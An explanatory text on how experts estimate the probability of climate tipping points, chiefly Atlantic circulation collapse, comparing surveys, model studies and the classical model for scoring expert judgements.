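Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, 11 of whom gave a probability that the Atlantic circulation would collapse, or that its collapse would become inevitable, by 2100. Three of the 11, numbered 8, 11 and 12 in the published results, thought this impossible within the century. The other eight gave probabilities above zero, and their answers differed more as the assumed warming increased. The highest answers for 2 and 4 °C in the table come from a summary by Kriegler and colleagues.

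| Warming from 2000 to 2100 | Spread of the 11 answers | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 4 experts at 5% or more | About 20% |
| 4 °C | 3 experts at 40% or more | About 60% |
| 6 °C | 6 experts at 10% or more, including 4 at 50% or more | 90%, from 2 experts |

At 4 °C, three experts gave a probability of zero, three gave between 40 and 60 percent, and five fell between those two groups, so an average would reflect hardly any expert's opinion.

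The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's 2007 press release on the interviews, *Risk of breakdown of Atlantic Ocean circulation*, reported that two thirds of the experts put the probability of a shutdown between 10 and 60 percent at 4 °C. Two thirds of 12 is eight experts, which is hard to reconcile with the paper, where only six gave 10 percent or more even at 6 °C. Both counts could be right if some experts thought 6 °C impossible and gave no answer for it. The institute also announced that most of the experts thought 2 °C of further warming could trigger a shutdown. In the paper, only four put the chance at 5 percent or more, so this is true only if several others gave a probability between zero and 5 percent.

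The experts also disagreed about what would happen to the current if it didn't collapse. For a quadrupling of CO2, their best estimates of its weakening by 2100 ranged from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 10 to 50 percent in climate models of the time. Most experts expected the current to recover in later centuries, but two thought a permanent collapse was the most likely outcome, one expected a temporary shutdown, and one thought recovery and collapse were equally likely. For a doubling of CO2, seven experts' 90 percent ranges included a strengthening of up to 30 percent. The current didn't collapse in any of the 11 climate models in a 2005 comparison within 140 simulated years under a quadrupling, so the experts who gave high probabilities of collapse were not just repeating the models.

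### Five systems at three levels of warming

Kriegler and colleagues had 63 usable answers on their five main events, each giving a probability range for low, medium and high warming. To summarise them, they called the chance of triggering an event "remote" if an expert's upper probability was no more than 0.1, "significant" if the lower probability was at least 0.1, and "large" if the lower probability was at least 0.5.

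An answer counts as "not remote" if its upper probability is above 0.1, so even an expert who knows nothing and answers with a range from 0 to 1 qualifies. To count as "significant", an answer has to exclude every probability below 0.1, so a range from 0 to 0.5 is neither remote nor significant. The table shows the strongest statement that a majority of experts supported in each case, with warming measured from 2000.

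| System | Below 2 °C | 2–4 °C | Above 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | No majority (41% "not remote") | Not remote | Significant |
| Greenland ice sheet | Not remote | Significant | Large |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Not remote | Not remote | Significant |
| Amazon rainforest | Not remote | Significant | Large |
| El Niño | No majority (33% "not remote") | Not remote | Significant |

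Greenland worried participants most at modest warming. Some upper probabilities reached 0.9 even in the low corridor, and half of the core experts considered the probability "large" in the medium one. In 2007 the IPCC estimated that Greenland's surface would begin to lose more ice than it gains somewhere between 1.3 and 4.0 °C above the temperature in 2000. That range covers part of the low corridor and all of the medium one, so an expert could plausibly believe that less than 2 °C would be enough. Expert M3, the dissenter mentioned earlier, thought the loss probably avoidable at any level of warming, and expert D7 gave a similar answer for West Antarctica. Both rated their own expertise at 1, the lowest score, but low ratings were common for Greenland, where 11 of the 13 experts who gave probabilities rated themselves 1 or 2.

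On West Antarctica, five of the 14 experts gave themselves the top rating, but the answers were still very uncertain. No model estimates existed at the time of how likely the ice sheet was to disintegrate. Participants also mentioned that nobody knew how large it had been in earlier warm periods, or how much of its current change was a slow adjustment left over from the last ice age. The high upper probabilities for medium and high warming may reflect recent observations of floating ice shelves breaking up and the glaciers behind them speeding up.

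For the Atlantic, probabilities were low in the low warming corridor, and more warming mainly raised the upper probabilities. It made participants less willing to rule out a collapse but did much less to convince them that one would happen. The El Niño answers followed the same pattern up to a point, then split into two groups. Experts N8 and N14 relied on comparisons of many models, which showed no consistent trend in El Niño as the climate warmed. The others gave more weight to the few models that best reproduced the present tropical Pacific, some of which moved toward El Niño conditions. The two sceptics, N8 and N14, each rated their own expertise at 3, and only one of the ten El Niño experts gave a higher score.

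This dispute also affected the answers for the Amazon, because El Niño brings drought there. Above 4 °C, the answers for the forest clustered above 0.5, except for that of expert A6, who considered a more persistent El Niño a remote possibility. The team numbered the participants separately for each system, so readers can't tell whether A6 was also one of the El Niño sceptics. The other experts may have agreed partly because they drew on the same vegetation models. These had shown the forest dying back when modellers imposed a strong drying, although scientists still disputed how much the rain would decrease. Lam and Majszak describe a loop in which models shape the judgement of the scientists who then assess the models, and warn that it can lead to overconfidence. Agreement among experts who have read the same few simulations is weaker evidence than agreement among experts who formed their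 opinions independently.

### Uncertain experts and divided experts

The survey's chart for Greenland above 4 °C has 13 vertical bars, one for each expert, on a scale from 0 to 1. A further bar on the right combines the core experts' answers. Each expert's bar runs from their lower probability to their upper one, so its length shows how ambiguous the matter was to that expert. Differences in the bars' positions on the scale show how much the experts disagreed.

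If expert i's range runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, its width is uᵢ − lᵢ. Experts i and j contradict each other only if one range ends before the other begins, that is, if

uᵢ < lⱼ or uⱼ < lᵢ

Suppose one expert gives a probability range of 0.1 to 0.6 and another gives 0.4 to 0.9. The ranges look very different, but both experts could accept a probability of 0.5. If the ranges were 0 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.9, no probability would suit both experts.

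In the Greenland chart, at least seven of the 13 bars begin at 0.5 or higher, since a majority of the experts called the probability "large". M3 thought it likely that the loss was avoidable. If "likely" has the IPCC's meaning of at least 66 percent, M3's upper probability of triggering the loss was no more than 0.34, which is too low to be consistent with any of the seven. The West Antarctica chart differs because the uncertainty was large throughout, and wide bars overlap easily.

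Suppose ten advisers all say that the probability of some collapse is between 0.1 and 0.9. A government that plans for 0.5 is using a number consistent with all ten answers. If five advisers instead say exactly 0.1 and five say exactly 0.9, all ten reject 0.5. More research might settle this second case quickly by showing that one group relied on a faulty model. In the first case, no adviser has a firm view to refute.

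Many of the ranges were wide, and they varied a lot from one expert to another. A third of all the ranges, and 38 percent of those from core experts, covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Several covered nearly the whole scale, which is close to expressing complete ignorance. The core experts' figure suggests that the wide ranges didn't come mainly from people answering outside their own field. Specialists may have been more aware of what the models left out.

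The width of a bar is only a rough measure of ambiguity, because the team encouraged experts to give wide ranges and each corridor covers many temperatures. The mix of temperatures probably matters most for Greenland in the low and medium corridors, where its estimated thresholds lay.

Zickfeld's interviews have the opposite limitation. Each expert gave a single probability at each temperature, so the answers show the scatter between experts but not each expert's ambiguity. An expert who was confident in an answer of 40 percent looks the same as one who was unsure of it. The interviewees also gave full probability distributions for the change in flow, but a wide distribution isn't the same thing as ambiguity. Someone rolling two fair dice faces a wide range of totals but knows the probability of each exactly. Millner and colleagues tested this for climate sensitivity and found that scientists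 who gave wider than average ranges were not noticeably more likely to make the inconsistent bets that reveal ambiguity (P = 0.574), though 29 people is a small sample for detecting a difference.

### What a zero means

The three interviewees who gave a collapse a probability of zero were making a strong claim. It implies that they would have accepted almost nothing for the ticket that pays a dollar if a collapse occurs.

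A lower probability of zero in the larger survey is a much weaker claim, because it does not limit what the expert would charge for the ticket. Someone who answers 0 to 0.9 has no firm evidence that the ice will be lost, but would want 90 cents before promising to pay a dollar if it were. Experts express confidence that a system is safe only when they give an upper probability close to zero.

The survey collected 63 answers for each warming corridor. The lower probability was zero in about 45 of them for low warming, 21 for medium and 6 for high. So in roughly 39 cases, the expert gave a lower probability of zero for low warming but a positive one for high warming. This shows that the participants were responding to the temperatures and not just expressing a general level of worry.

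Many of the answers behind the 45 zeros for low warming had upper probabilities above 0.1, as the majorities for "not remote" on both ice sheets and the Amazon show. The zeros are therefore not 45 votes that the climate would be safe below 2 °C. The 57 or so positive lower probabilities for high warming are not all warnings either, since 0.01 is also positive. The "significant" and "large" labels are more useful for identifying warnings.

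### What a refusal means

The table divides the survey's 17 refusals between the two reasons that participants could choose.

| System | Gave a usable range | Refused: probability inappropriate | Refused: event not dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon rainforest | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| El Niño | 10 | 3 | 1 |

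A refusal therefore doesn't correspond to any one probability. The expert who thought Greenland's loss too slow to be dangerous may have considered it almost certain. The three who doubted that the Amazon's dieback was dangerous gave reasons such as its limited effect on the global climate, which has no bearing on whether the trees would survive. Some refusals of the other kind came from experts who thought an event very unlikely, but others came from experts who found the models or the geological record inconclusive and might have given a probability range of 0 to 1.

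The choice of options also limited who gave probabilities, since only experts who agreed that an event was potentially dangerous went on to estimate its probability. If scientists who consider an event harmless also tend to consider it unlikely, the published ranges are too high to represent the field. It isn't obvious that they do, and the Greenland refusal suggests that the opposite can happen.

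The team may also have calculated its percentages from everyone who responded, including those who refused to give a range. For the Atlantic, 41 percent matches 9 of the 22 scientists who responded but no whole number of the 16 who gave a range. For El Niño, 33 percent matches 5 of the 15 who responded but no whole number of the 10 who gave a range. If the team did count this way, 9 of the 16 experts who gave a range for the Atlantic, a slim majority, thought a collapse "not remote" even below 2 °C, so the table would not show that most of them dismissed the risk at low warming. The majorities for the other cases would also be majorities of everyone who responded, which makes them stronger than they look.

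### Uncertain is not the same as remote

Kriegler and colleagues concluded that the large uncertainty among experts does not imply that the experts considered the events remote, and they rejected the common description of tipping points as high-consequence, low-probability events.

An expert who answers 0 to 0.9 has not judged the event either probable or improbable, so that answer does not support a policy that treats the event as improbable. If all 63 answers had looked like this, the survey would have shown only that nobody knew, and "not remote" would have been true only because no expert had ruled out a high probability.

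The second part depends on the lower probabilities, which support it above 4 °C. For each of the five systems, a majority of experts gave a lower probability of at least 0.1, even though the questionnaire had encouraged them to be cautious. The team found that many of the experts' lower probabilities were considerably higher than the probabilities of catastrophe in economic studies. Nordhaus and a co-author had assumed in 2000 that a catastrophe costing 25 percent of world output had a probability of 0.012 at 2.5 °C of warming and 0.068 at 6 °C. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review allowed for a loss of 5 to 20 percent, with a probability that was zero up to 5 °C and rose by 0.1 for each further degree. The team acknowledged that the comparison is loose because nobody knew what the tipping events would cost. Greenland's ice, for example, could pass the point of no return in 2150 but not cause a loss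 as large as 25 percent of income for centuries.

The evidence that the events weren't remote is weaker below 2 °C. Most lower probabilities were zero, so the claim depends on upper probabilities, which the instructions and the width of the corridors tended to raise.

Selection is the most serious threat to the conclusion, because the participants were volunteers and the majorities may have been narrow. The paper doesn't give their size. If nine of the 16 Atlantic experts considered the risk above 4 °C "significant", two more sceptics would have removed the majority. The same would be true of a majority of six out of ten on El Niño.

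The interviews offer a partial check on the survey. Zickfeld and colleagues invited their experts individually, so their results can't be explained by a general call that attracted worried scientists. At 6 °C, six of the 11 who answered gave a probability of at least 10 percent. That is also a thin majority, but it matches the survey's finding that most Atlantic experts considered the risk "significant" above 4 °C. The check is weaker because five people took part in both studies and because the interviews, unlike the survey, did not run to 2200. It also covers only the Atlantic. For the Amazon and El Niño, where about a quarter of those who responded refused to give a probability, there was no comparable panel to set beside the survey's volunteers.

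The survey can't show what most glaciologists believed, because with different participants the share who thought Greenland's loss probable might have been smaller. But at least seven specialists, after a chance to see their colleagues' answers and revise their own, would not put the probability of losing Greenland's ice sheet below 0.5 for warming above 4 °C. Including more sceptics would not have removed those answers. Whether a government should act on the seven specialists' number, on M3's or on some mixture depends partly on how good their reasons were.

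## Finding out why experts disagree: the Atlantic circulation

Estimates published since 2021 put the chance that the Atlantic circulation will collapse anywhere from about 10 percent to 90 percent or more. In June 2026, 61 specialists met to work out where they disagreed. Their report and the estimates show what causes much of the spread. Some of the estimates contradict one another, but others are answers to different questions and could all be right.

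### The estimates side by side

The IPCC's position has become less definite over time. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the IPCC called a large abrupt transition this century "very unlikely", which on its scale means a probability below 10 percent, and thought it too early to assess the risk after 2100. In 2021 it expressed "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse will occur before 2100 but gave no probability. Keating paraphrases this as "unlikely", which on the panel's scale would mean below 33 percent. "Abrupt" here means taking three decades or less, so the 2021 statement doesn't cover a decline that takes a century.

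Most climate simulations stop in 2100. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) studied models that ran to 2300 or 2500 and found that the circulation often shut down after 2100. Keating reports that this happened in 25 percent of runs with low emissions, 30 percent with medium and 67 percent with very high. According to climatetippingpoints.info, the shares were 25, 37 and 70 percent, and the team inferred them partly by extrapolating trends.

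van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*, estimated the level of warming at which a collapse begins. They concluded that the circulation has a chance of more than 50 percent of starting to tip this century on a middle emission path, and at least 90 percent on a high one. Van Westen repeats both figures in The Maritime Executive's *Collapse of Key Atlantic Ocean Current May Begin as Early as 2060*, where the tipping point is the moment when deep mixing in the northern Atlantic stops.

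*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) gives the highest estimate for an early date, a 59 percent chance, plus or minus 17 points, of a collapse before 2050. It relies on reanalysis data, which modellers produce by fitting a model to past observations. The "more than 50%" that appeared in newspapers in April 2026 is Stefan Rahmstorf's personal judgement. In *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, he recalls a time when "we thought the chance of an AMOC shutdown was maybe 5%".

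According to Ellyn Lapointe's report for Gizmodo (2026), modellers estimate in a July 2026 preprint that the chance that a collapse has become unavoidable is 10 percent now and will be 80 percent by 2100 with the highest emissions.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Emissions | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2021) | Abrupt collapse | 2100 | No single path | Medium confidence that it won't happen | Models and the authors' judgement |
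| Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) | Shutdown | After 2100 | Low; medium; very high | 25%; 30–37%; 67–70% | Share of model runs, partly extrapolated |
| van Westen and colleagues | Tipping starts | 2100 | Middle; high | Over 50%; at least 90% | Estimated warming threshold |
| *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* | Collapse | 2050 | None given | 59% ± 17 | Reanalysis data |
| Rahmstorf (April 2026) | Shutdown | None given | None given | Over 50% | Personal judgement |
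| Preprint (July 2026) | Collapse unavoidable | Now; 2100 | Any; highest | 10%; 80% | Hundreds of runs of one model |

*The Probability of an AMOC Collapse Onset in the Twenty-First Century*, a review by Henk Dijkstra and René van Westen, isn't in the table because it surveys such estimates and examines whether current models are fit to produce them.

### How much of the gap is a difference of question

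For a fixed emission path, a shutdown may be complete by 2100, it may have become unavoidable by 2100, or it may happen at any time at all. Each of these events includes the one before it, so anyone's probabilities should satisfy

P(complete by 2100) ≤ P(unavoidable by 2100) ≤ P(happens eventually)

The IPCC's statement concerns only abrupt cases of the left-hand event, while the July preprint and van Westen's estimate concern the middle one. A low probability for the left-hand event is therefore compatible with a high probability for the middle one. Van Westen told Keating that a simulated circulation might still carry 12 sverdrups in 2100, about 70 percent of today's flow, but already be collapsing. Reporters can easily miss this distinction. Polskie Radio's *The Gulf Stream may already be beyond saving, study warns* (2026) first gives the preprint's 10 percent as the probability of a collapse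 by 2100, then explains that the modellers had estimated when a collapse becomes unavoidable.

The same ordering shows a conflict between two studies. On the middle emission path, van Westen's team puts the probability of tipping this century above 50 percent, but the circulation eventually shuts down in only 30 to 37 percent of the runs in Drijfhout's study. With high emissions, the figures are at least 90 percent and about 70 percent. If starting to tip means passing a point of no return, shutdown must be at least as likely as tipping, so nobody can consistently hold both sets of figures as probabilities. Van Westen co-authored both papers, which makes sense only if the shares of runs are not his probabilities.

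There are good reasons not to treat the share of model runs in which the circulation collapses as the probability of collapse. Suppose one modelling centre contributes five runs that all collapse, and five other centres contribute one run each that doesn't. Half the runs collapse, but only one model in six does. The models also omit meltwater from Greenland, which could make the share too low, and may exaggerate warming, which could make it too high. The share depends on which runs are counted, too. Under the highest emissions, 100 percent of the models that continued to 2300 lost their deep circulation. The lower figure of about 70 percent apparently includes models whose runs ended earlier.

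climatetippingpoints.info suggests that Rahmstorf's estimate came from these shares. If they matched real probabilities, and emissions were between the intermediate and the very high path, the chance of an eventual shutdown would be somewhere around 50 percent. Halfway between 37 and 70 is 53.5, but halfway between Keating's 30 and 67 is 48.5, so such a calculation can't establish that the chance is above 50 percent. Rahmstorf's remark names no date. If the reconstruction is right, it concerns the right-hand event in the formula, and a reader who took it to mean "by 2100" would be wrong. In the abstract of a talk, Rahmstorf (2026), in *AMOC tipping risk reconsidered*, says only that a full shutdown can no longer be considered "low probability". He says the same of a collapse of deep mixing in the subpolar North Atlantic, which is a smaller event.

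The word "collapse" also refers to different amounts of weakening. If the flow starts at 17 sverdrups, the common threshold of 6 sverdrups is a 65 percent loss. The website climatetippingpoints.info uses an 80 percent loss, which leaves 3.4 sverdrups, and the 2004 interviews used 90 percent, which leaves 1.7. In a 2025 comparison of 34 climate models, modellers called a collapse this century unlikely, although the circulation weakened by 54 percent over 90 years of extreme emissions. That loss would reduce a flow of 17 sverdrups to 7.8, not far above the 6-sverdrup threshold, and other scientists could have presented the same result as a warning.

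In an April 2026 study, Portmann and colleagues estimated that the circulation would weaken by 51 percent, plus or minus 8 points, on a medium emission path. Even a 59 percent weakening would not meet any of the definitions of collapse above. Some journalists mistook the 51 percent for a chance of collapse, and Channel 4 News told viewers that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown at over 50 percent.

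That study's estimate does conflict with that of Bonan and colleagues (2025), who expected the circulation to weaken by 18 to 43 percent by 2100, even with very high emissions. Both teams used observations to correct the models' projections. Bonan's team used a physical relationship between the circulation's depth and differences in water density. Portmann's team tried several statistical methods and chose the one that best predicted each model's future from the other models. This is a sensible test, but if all the models share an error, a method can pass it and still be wrong about the ocean. Choosing between the results depends partly on whether one trusts the physical relationship or the statistical method more, and current observations don't settle that.

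### Has it already weakened?

*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on the June workshop, which brought together oceanographers, climate modellers and specialists in past climates. Most participants agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms and that the record of direct measurements is still too short to show a human influence. Participants disagreed most about whether the circulation has weakened since about 1850.

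McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, point out that the IPCC has changed its assessment of whether the circulation has weakened several times. In 2013 the panel found no observational evidence of a long-term decline. In 2019 it had medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since 1850–1900, and in 2021 it had low confidence in a weakening during the 20th century. Climate models don't settle the question, because the models used in 2013 simulated a slowdown over the 20th century and those used in 2021 simulated a strengthening.

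Scientists reviewing the literature in 2026 still reached opposite conclusions. Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, argues that several lines of evidence together strongly support a past and continuing slowdown. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, cite a lack of evidence for downward trends in the observational records. Instruments at 26.5 degrees north have recorded a decline of roughly 1 sverdrup per decade since 2004, but part of it came from a wind-driven dip in 2009–10.

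The AI-assisted assessment by Buck and colleagues covered the same literature. Its 13 scientists logged 34 hours on the individual sections. They spent nearly 15 of those hours on the section about variability and slowdown, more than three times as long as on the section about tipping. Caesar was a co-author of the assessment, so it isn't an independent check on the opinion paper.

The dispute about the past matters because a circulation that has already responded to about 1.5 °C of warming is probably more sensitive than one that hasn't. The rules of probability show how much of a disagreement it can explain:

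P(tips) = P(tips | has weakened) × P(has weakened) + P(tips | has not) × P(has not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two oceanographers, Anna and Ben, both put the chance of tipping at 0.4 if the circulation has weakened and 0.1 if it hasn't. Anna is 90 percent sure that it has weakened, and Ben is only 20 percent sure. Anna's overall probability is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37, and Ben's is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. A reconstruction of the past that settled whether the circulation has weakened would bring their estimates together. A third colleague, Carla, is as sure as Anna that it has weakened, but she puts the chance of tipping at 0.1 if it has and 0.05 if it hasn't, which gives about 0.1 overall. The same reconstruction wouldn't close the gap between her estimate and Anna's.

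### Does the cold patch record it?

Much of the evidence for a past slowdown comes from a patch of ocean south of Greenland that has cooled while most of the world has warmed. The circulation carries much of its heat there, so a weaker circulation would leave the patch colder. If the link is reliable, old temperature measurements from ships can be used to estimate the circulation's past strength, which was not measured directly. Oceanographers call this kind of indirect evidence a fingerprint.

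Workshop participants agreed that the patch and the circulation are related, but disagreed deeply on how. Changes in winds, clouds and air pollution can also cool the surface, as can natural variation. The relationship may also have changed over time, so a formula that fits the past 20 years, when instruments measured both quantities, could give the wrong flow for 1900.

This dispute underlies the previous one. A scientist who distrusts the patch as evidence loses one of the main reasons for believing that the circulation has weakened, and may therefore give a lower probability of tipping without disagreeing about how tipping works.

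### Can it tip under realistic warming?

Workshop participants found it plausible that today's circulation has more than one stable state, as Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues conclude in *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2026), but disagreed about how likely warming is to push the ocean from one state to another. In Stommel's tanks, a second state exists whenever R is between 1 and 2.33, so we can know that it exists without knowing how close R is to 2.33.

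The experiments that modellers have used most to find the tipping point are also in doubt. In a "hosing" experiment, they add fresh water to the simulated North Atlantic and watch whether the circulation recovers when they stop. After one such test, with 0.3 sverdrups of fresh water, the circulation recovered in four of eight models and stayed weak in the other four. But Greenland can't melt that fast, and the workshop report argues that real warming may start the change in another way, because warmer air stops the ocean from losing heat. MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend experiments driven by CO2 instead. Experts who based their probabilities mainly on hosing results have reason to reconsider them, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower them, since warming and fresh water may also act together.

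Experts also disagree about which way the models err. Oceanographers long thought the models made the circulation too stable, partly because they leave out Greenland's meltwater. If so, the real risk would be higher than the simulations implied. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks now ask whether the newer models have become too unstable. Some warm too much in response to CO2 and react too strongly when air pollution falls, and either fault could produce a false collapse. Drijfhout led the 2025 study that found so many collapses, so he is checking whether his own result is an artefact. Until someone traces the mechanism in each model, the shares of runs that collapse could be too high or too low.

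The temperature at which the circulation collapses may also depend on the speed of warming. An older estimate put the threshold at 4 °C, without a time horizon, while van Westen's group puts it near 2.5 °C at projected rates of warming. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) explains that if conditions change too fast, the circulation may fail to keep up with its shifting stable state and collapse at a temperature it could have withstood under slower warming. Going from about 1.5 °C today to 2.5 °C in 2060 requires 0.29 °C per decade, which is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36. Two experts who quote 2.5 and 4 °C may therefore disagree about the ocean, or they may be assuming different rates of warming.

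### What early warnings can't yet show

Some estimates avoid climate models and look for signs of instability in past records. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and statisticians call this critical slowing down. In a simple version, the departure from average in one year is *a* times the departure in the year before, plus random noise. The variance of the departures is then

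variance = s² / (1 − a²)

where s² is the variance of the noise. As the tipping point approaches, *a* rises toward 1. An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the variance from 1.33 s² to 5.26 s², about fourfold. The records should therefore show larger and longer-lasting swings before a collapse.

In 2023, Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen applied this idea to sea temperatures and predicted a collapse between 2037 and 2109. Most of the workshop's participants agreed that such signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because of false positives. Better thermometers can cause these, because random errors in old ship measurements hide the link between one year's temperature and the next. As the errors shrink, *a* seems to rise even if the ocean hasn't changed.

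None of the 27 climate models examined in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026) shows the signal in sea temperatures between 1850 and 2014, although the observations do. Boers infers that the signal probably reflects a real loss of stability in the circulation, because no other physical process in the models can produce it. This is a useful argument against explanations such as clouds or winds, but a weaker one against measurement error, which isn't a physical process in the models. Boers told Keating that early warnings can't predict when the circulation will tip, so his disagreement with the workshop is only about whether the signal is real, not whether it gives a date or a probability.

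The participants also thought the evidence that the circulation collapsed completely during the last ice age was weaker than it once seemed, though the circulation's strength and structure almost certainly changed. An expert whose probability depends on those past collapses should probably lower it a little.

### What drives the current: answers from 2004

Zickfeld and colleagues had each expert sort cards listing nine processes by their importance to the current's strength before industrialisation. These rankings make it possible to connect the experts' views of the mechanism with their probabilities. Seven experts ranked the exchange of heat with the air first, some in a tie with other processes. Five gave first place to the small-scale turbulence that brings deep water back up, but two others ranked it sixth.

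The three experts who called a collapse this century impossible all held unusual views about what matters most:

- Expert 11 was the only one to put the winds that draw up deep water in the Southern Ocean first.
- Expert 12 alone gave changes in North Atlantic winds first place among the influences on the current's future. Stronger winds, he argued, would cool the water and strengthen the sinking.
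- Expert 8 thought the most important influence would be the difference in density between the North and South Atlantic.

An expert who believes that Southern Ocean winds drive the circulation would understandably worry less about fresh water near Greenland. The 2025 comparison of 34 models supports that belief, because those winds kept some overturning going in every case. But three people are a small sample, and an unusual view could also lead an expert to give collapse a high probability. Expert 4, who added a deep current near 30 degrees north to the list of influences, thought permanent collapse was the most likely result of quadrupling CO2.

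The experts also differed in how much they trusted climate models. They scored how well the models represented each process, from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good). Heat exchange averaged 3.7, the turbulence that five experts had ranked first averaged 2.0, and meltwater from glaciers averaged 1.4. Expert 9 thought recovery and collapse equally likely, even though most models showed a recovery, because the models represented the Nordic Seas and the Greenland ice sheet so badly. An expert who trusted the same simulations more would have given collapse a lower probability. Half of the experts believed the current's response was predictable in principle, but the other half thought predictions could give only a broad range even with full knowledge of the ocean, so they would not have expected research to remove all the disagreement.

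### A checklist for comparing two expert probabilities

1. Write down the event, the deadline and the emissions or warming behind each number. If one of them is missing, ask the expert.
2. Check that both numbers are probabilities. An average weakening, a share of model runs and a level of confidence are not.
3. See whether one event includes the other. If the narrower event has the lower number, the experts may agree. If it has the higher one, at least one of them must be wrong, or the numbers mean different things.
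4. Ask both experts the same fully specified question. If the gap closes, they had been answering different questions.
5. If a gap remains, ask which finding each expert relies on most and what probability each would give if that finding turned out to be false. If they converge whenever they assume the same facts, as Anna and Ben do, they disagree about the evidence, and research could settle it.
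6. If they still differ when they assume the same facts, as Anna and Carla do, the difference is one of judgement. Ask how much each expert trusts the models, in which direction they expect the models to be wrong, and how much room they leave for processes nobody has modelled.
7. Look for shared authors, models and data. Two estimates from the same simulations shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

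## Testing whether the judgements are any good

When two experts accept the same facts but give different probabilities, a sensible way to choose between them is to compare how accurate their past forecasts were. This works for weather forecasters, who can be compared within a season, but not for tipping points. Researchers who want to test climate experts therefore have to score them on other questions from their field, then decide how much those scores count for questions about the Atlantic or the ice sheets.

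### Why nobody can score the forecast itself

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. Checking this takes many events, and each tipping element offers only one, perhaps centuries from now.

A single outcome would settle little about which experts judge well. Suppose one oceanographer gives a probability of 0.05 that the Atlantic circulation will start to collapse by 2100, and another gives 0.5. If the collapse starts by then, the second will have given the actual outcome ten times the probability that the first did, which is fairly strong evidence in the second's favour. If it doesn't, the first will have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.5, a ratio of less than two to one. That is slightly weaker evidence for the first expert than a single toss of heads is for a coin having heads on both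 sides. One outcome can prove an expert wrong only if they answered 0 or 1, as three of the scientists whom Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed did about a collapse this century.

Many of the probabilities also depend on conditions that may never hold. Kriegler and colleagues asked about three warming corridors, and the planet can follow at most one. A forecast needs a deadline too, because, as Franco Du Plessis and colleagues point out in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, nobody can test a prediction that tipping will happen at some unspecified time. Rahmstorf's "more than 50%" for a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation has no date, so the absence of a shutdown by any given year can't count against it.

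### Scoring experts on questions with answers

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts on questions whose answers the analyst can look up. The method is known as the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say its distinguishing feature is that it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which data can support or undermine. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their answers.

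The analyst first writes test questions, often about ten, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how they will do in their own field. For a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the analysts asked nine experts for figures such as the commercial fish catch in 2006, which government agencies published only after the interviews.

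For each question, the expert gives three values. She thinks the true answer has a 5 percent chance of lying below the lowest, a 50 percent chance of lying below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of lying below the highest. Her values divide the possible answers into four bands, and if her beliefs are accurate, the truth should fall into these bands 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Here is how one expert might do on ten questions:

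| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expected out of ten | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% value | 5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Between her 5% and 50% values | 45% | 4.5 | 3 |
| Between her 50% and 95% values | 45% | 4.5 | 3 |
| Above her 95% value | 5% | 0.5 | 2 |

Four answers fell outside her 90 percent ranges, where she expected one. The calibration score measures how easily bad luck could explain a mismatch of this size. With N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the analyst computes

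G = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here G is 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 20 × (0.555 − 0.243), or about 6.22. For an accurate expert, G roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom and exceeds 6.22 about 10 percent of the time. This expert's calibration score is therefore 0.10.

Scores fall quickly as the misses add up. With three answers in each outer band and two in each middle one, the score would be about 0.002. These scores are approximate because the chi-square curve is inexact for only ten questions. An exact calculation for the first example gives about 0.06. Colson and Cooke's simpler test counts only how many answers fall outside the 90 percent ranges, and an accurate expert would have four or more out of ten outside them about 1 percent of the time. The calibration score is more lenient because it also tests for other errors, such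 as putting every median too high. Colson and Cooke use the calibration score to grade experts, not to accept or reject them.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the method also scores information, meaning how tightly her values concentrate the probability. The analyst spreads probability evenly over a range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, with a margin of 10 percent at each end. If rᵢ is the share of that even spread lying in band i, then

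information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

which is zero for an expert whose answer is no sharper than the even spread. Colson and Cooke compare two 90 percent ranges for a quantity between 0 and 1, one from 0.03 to 0.90 and the other from 0.05 to 0.10. If both medians lie in the middle of their ranges, the information scores are about 0.02 and 2.5.

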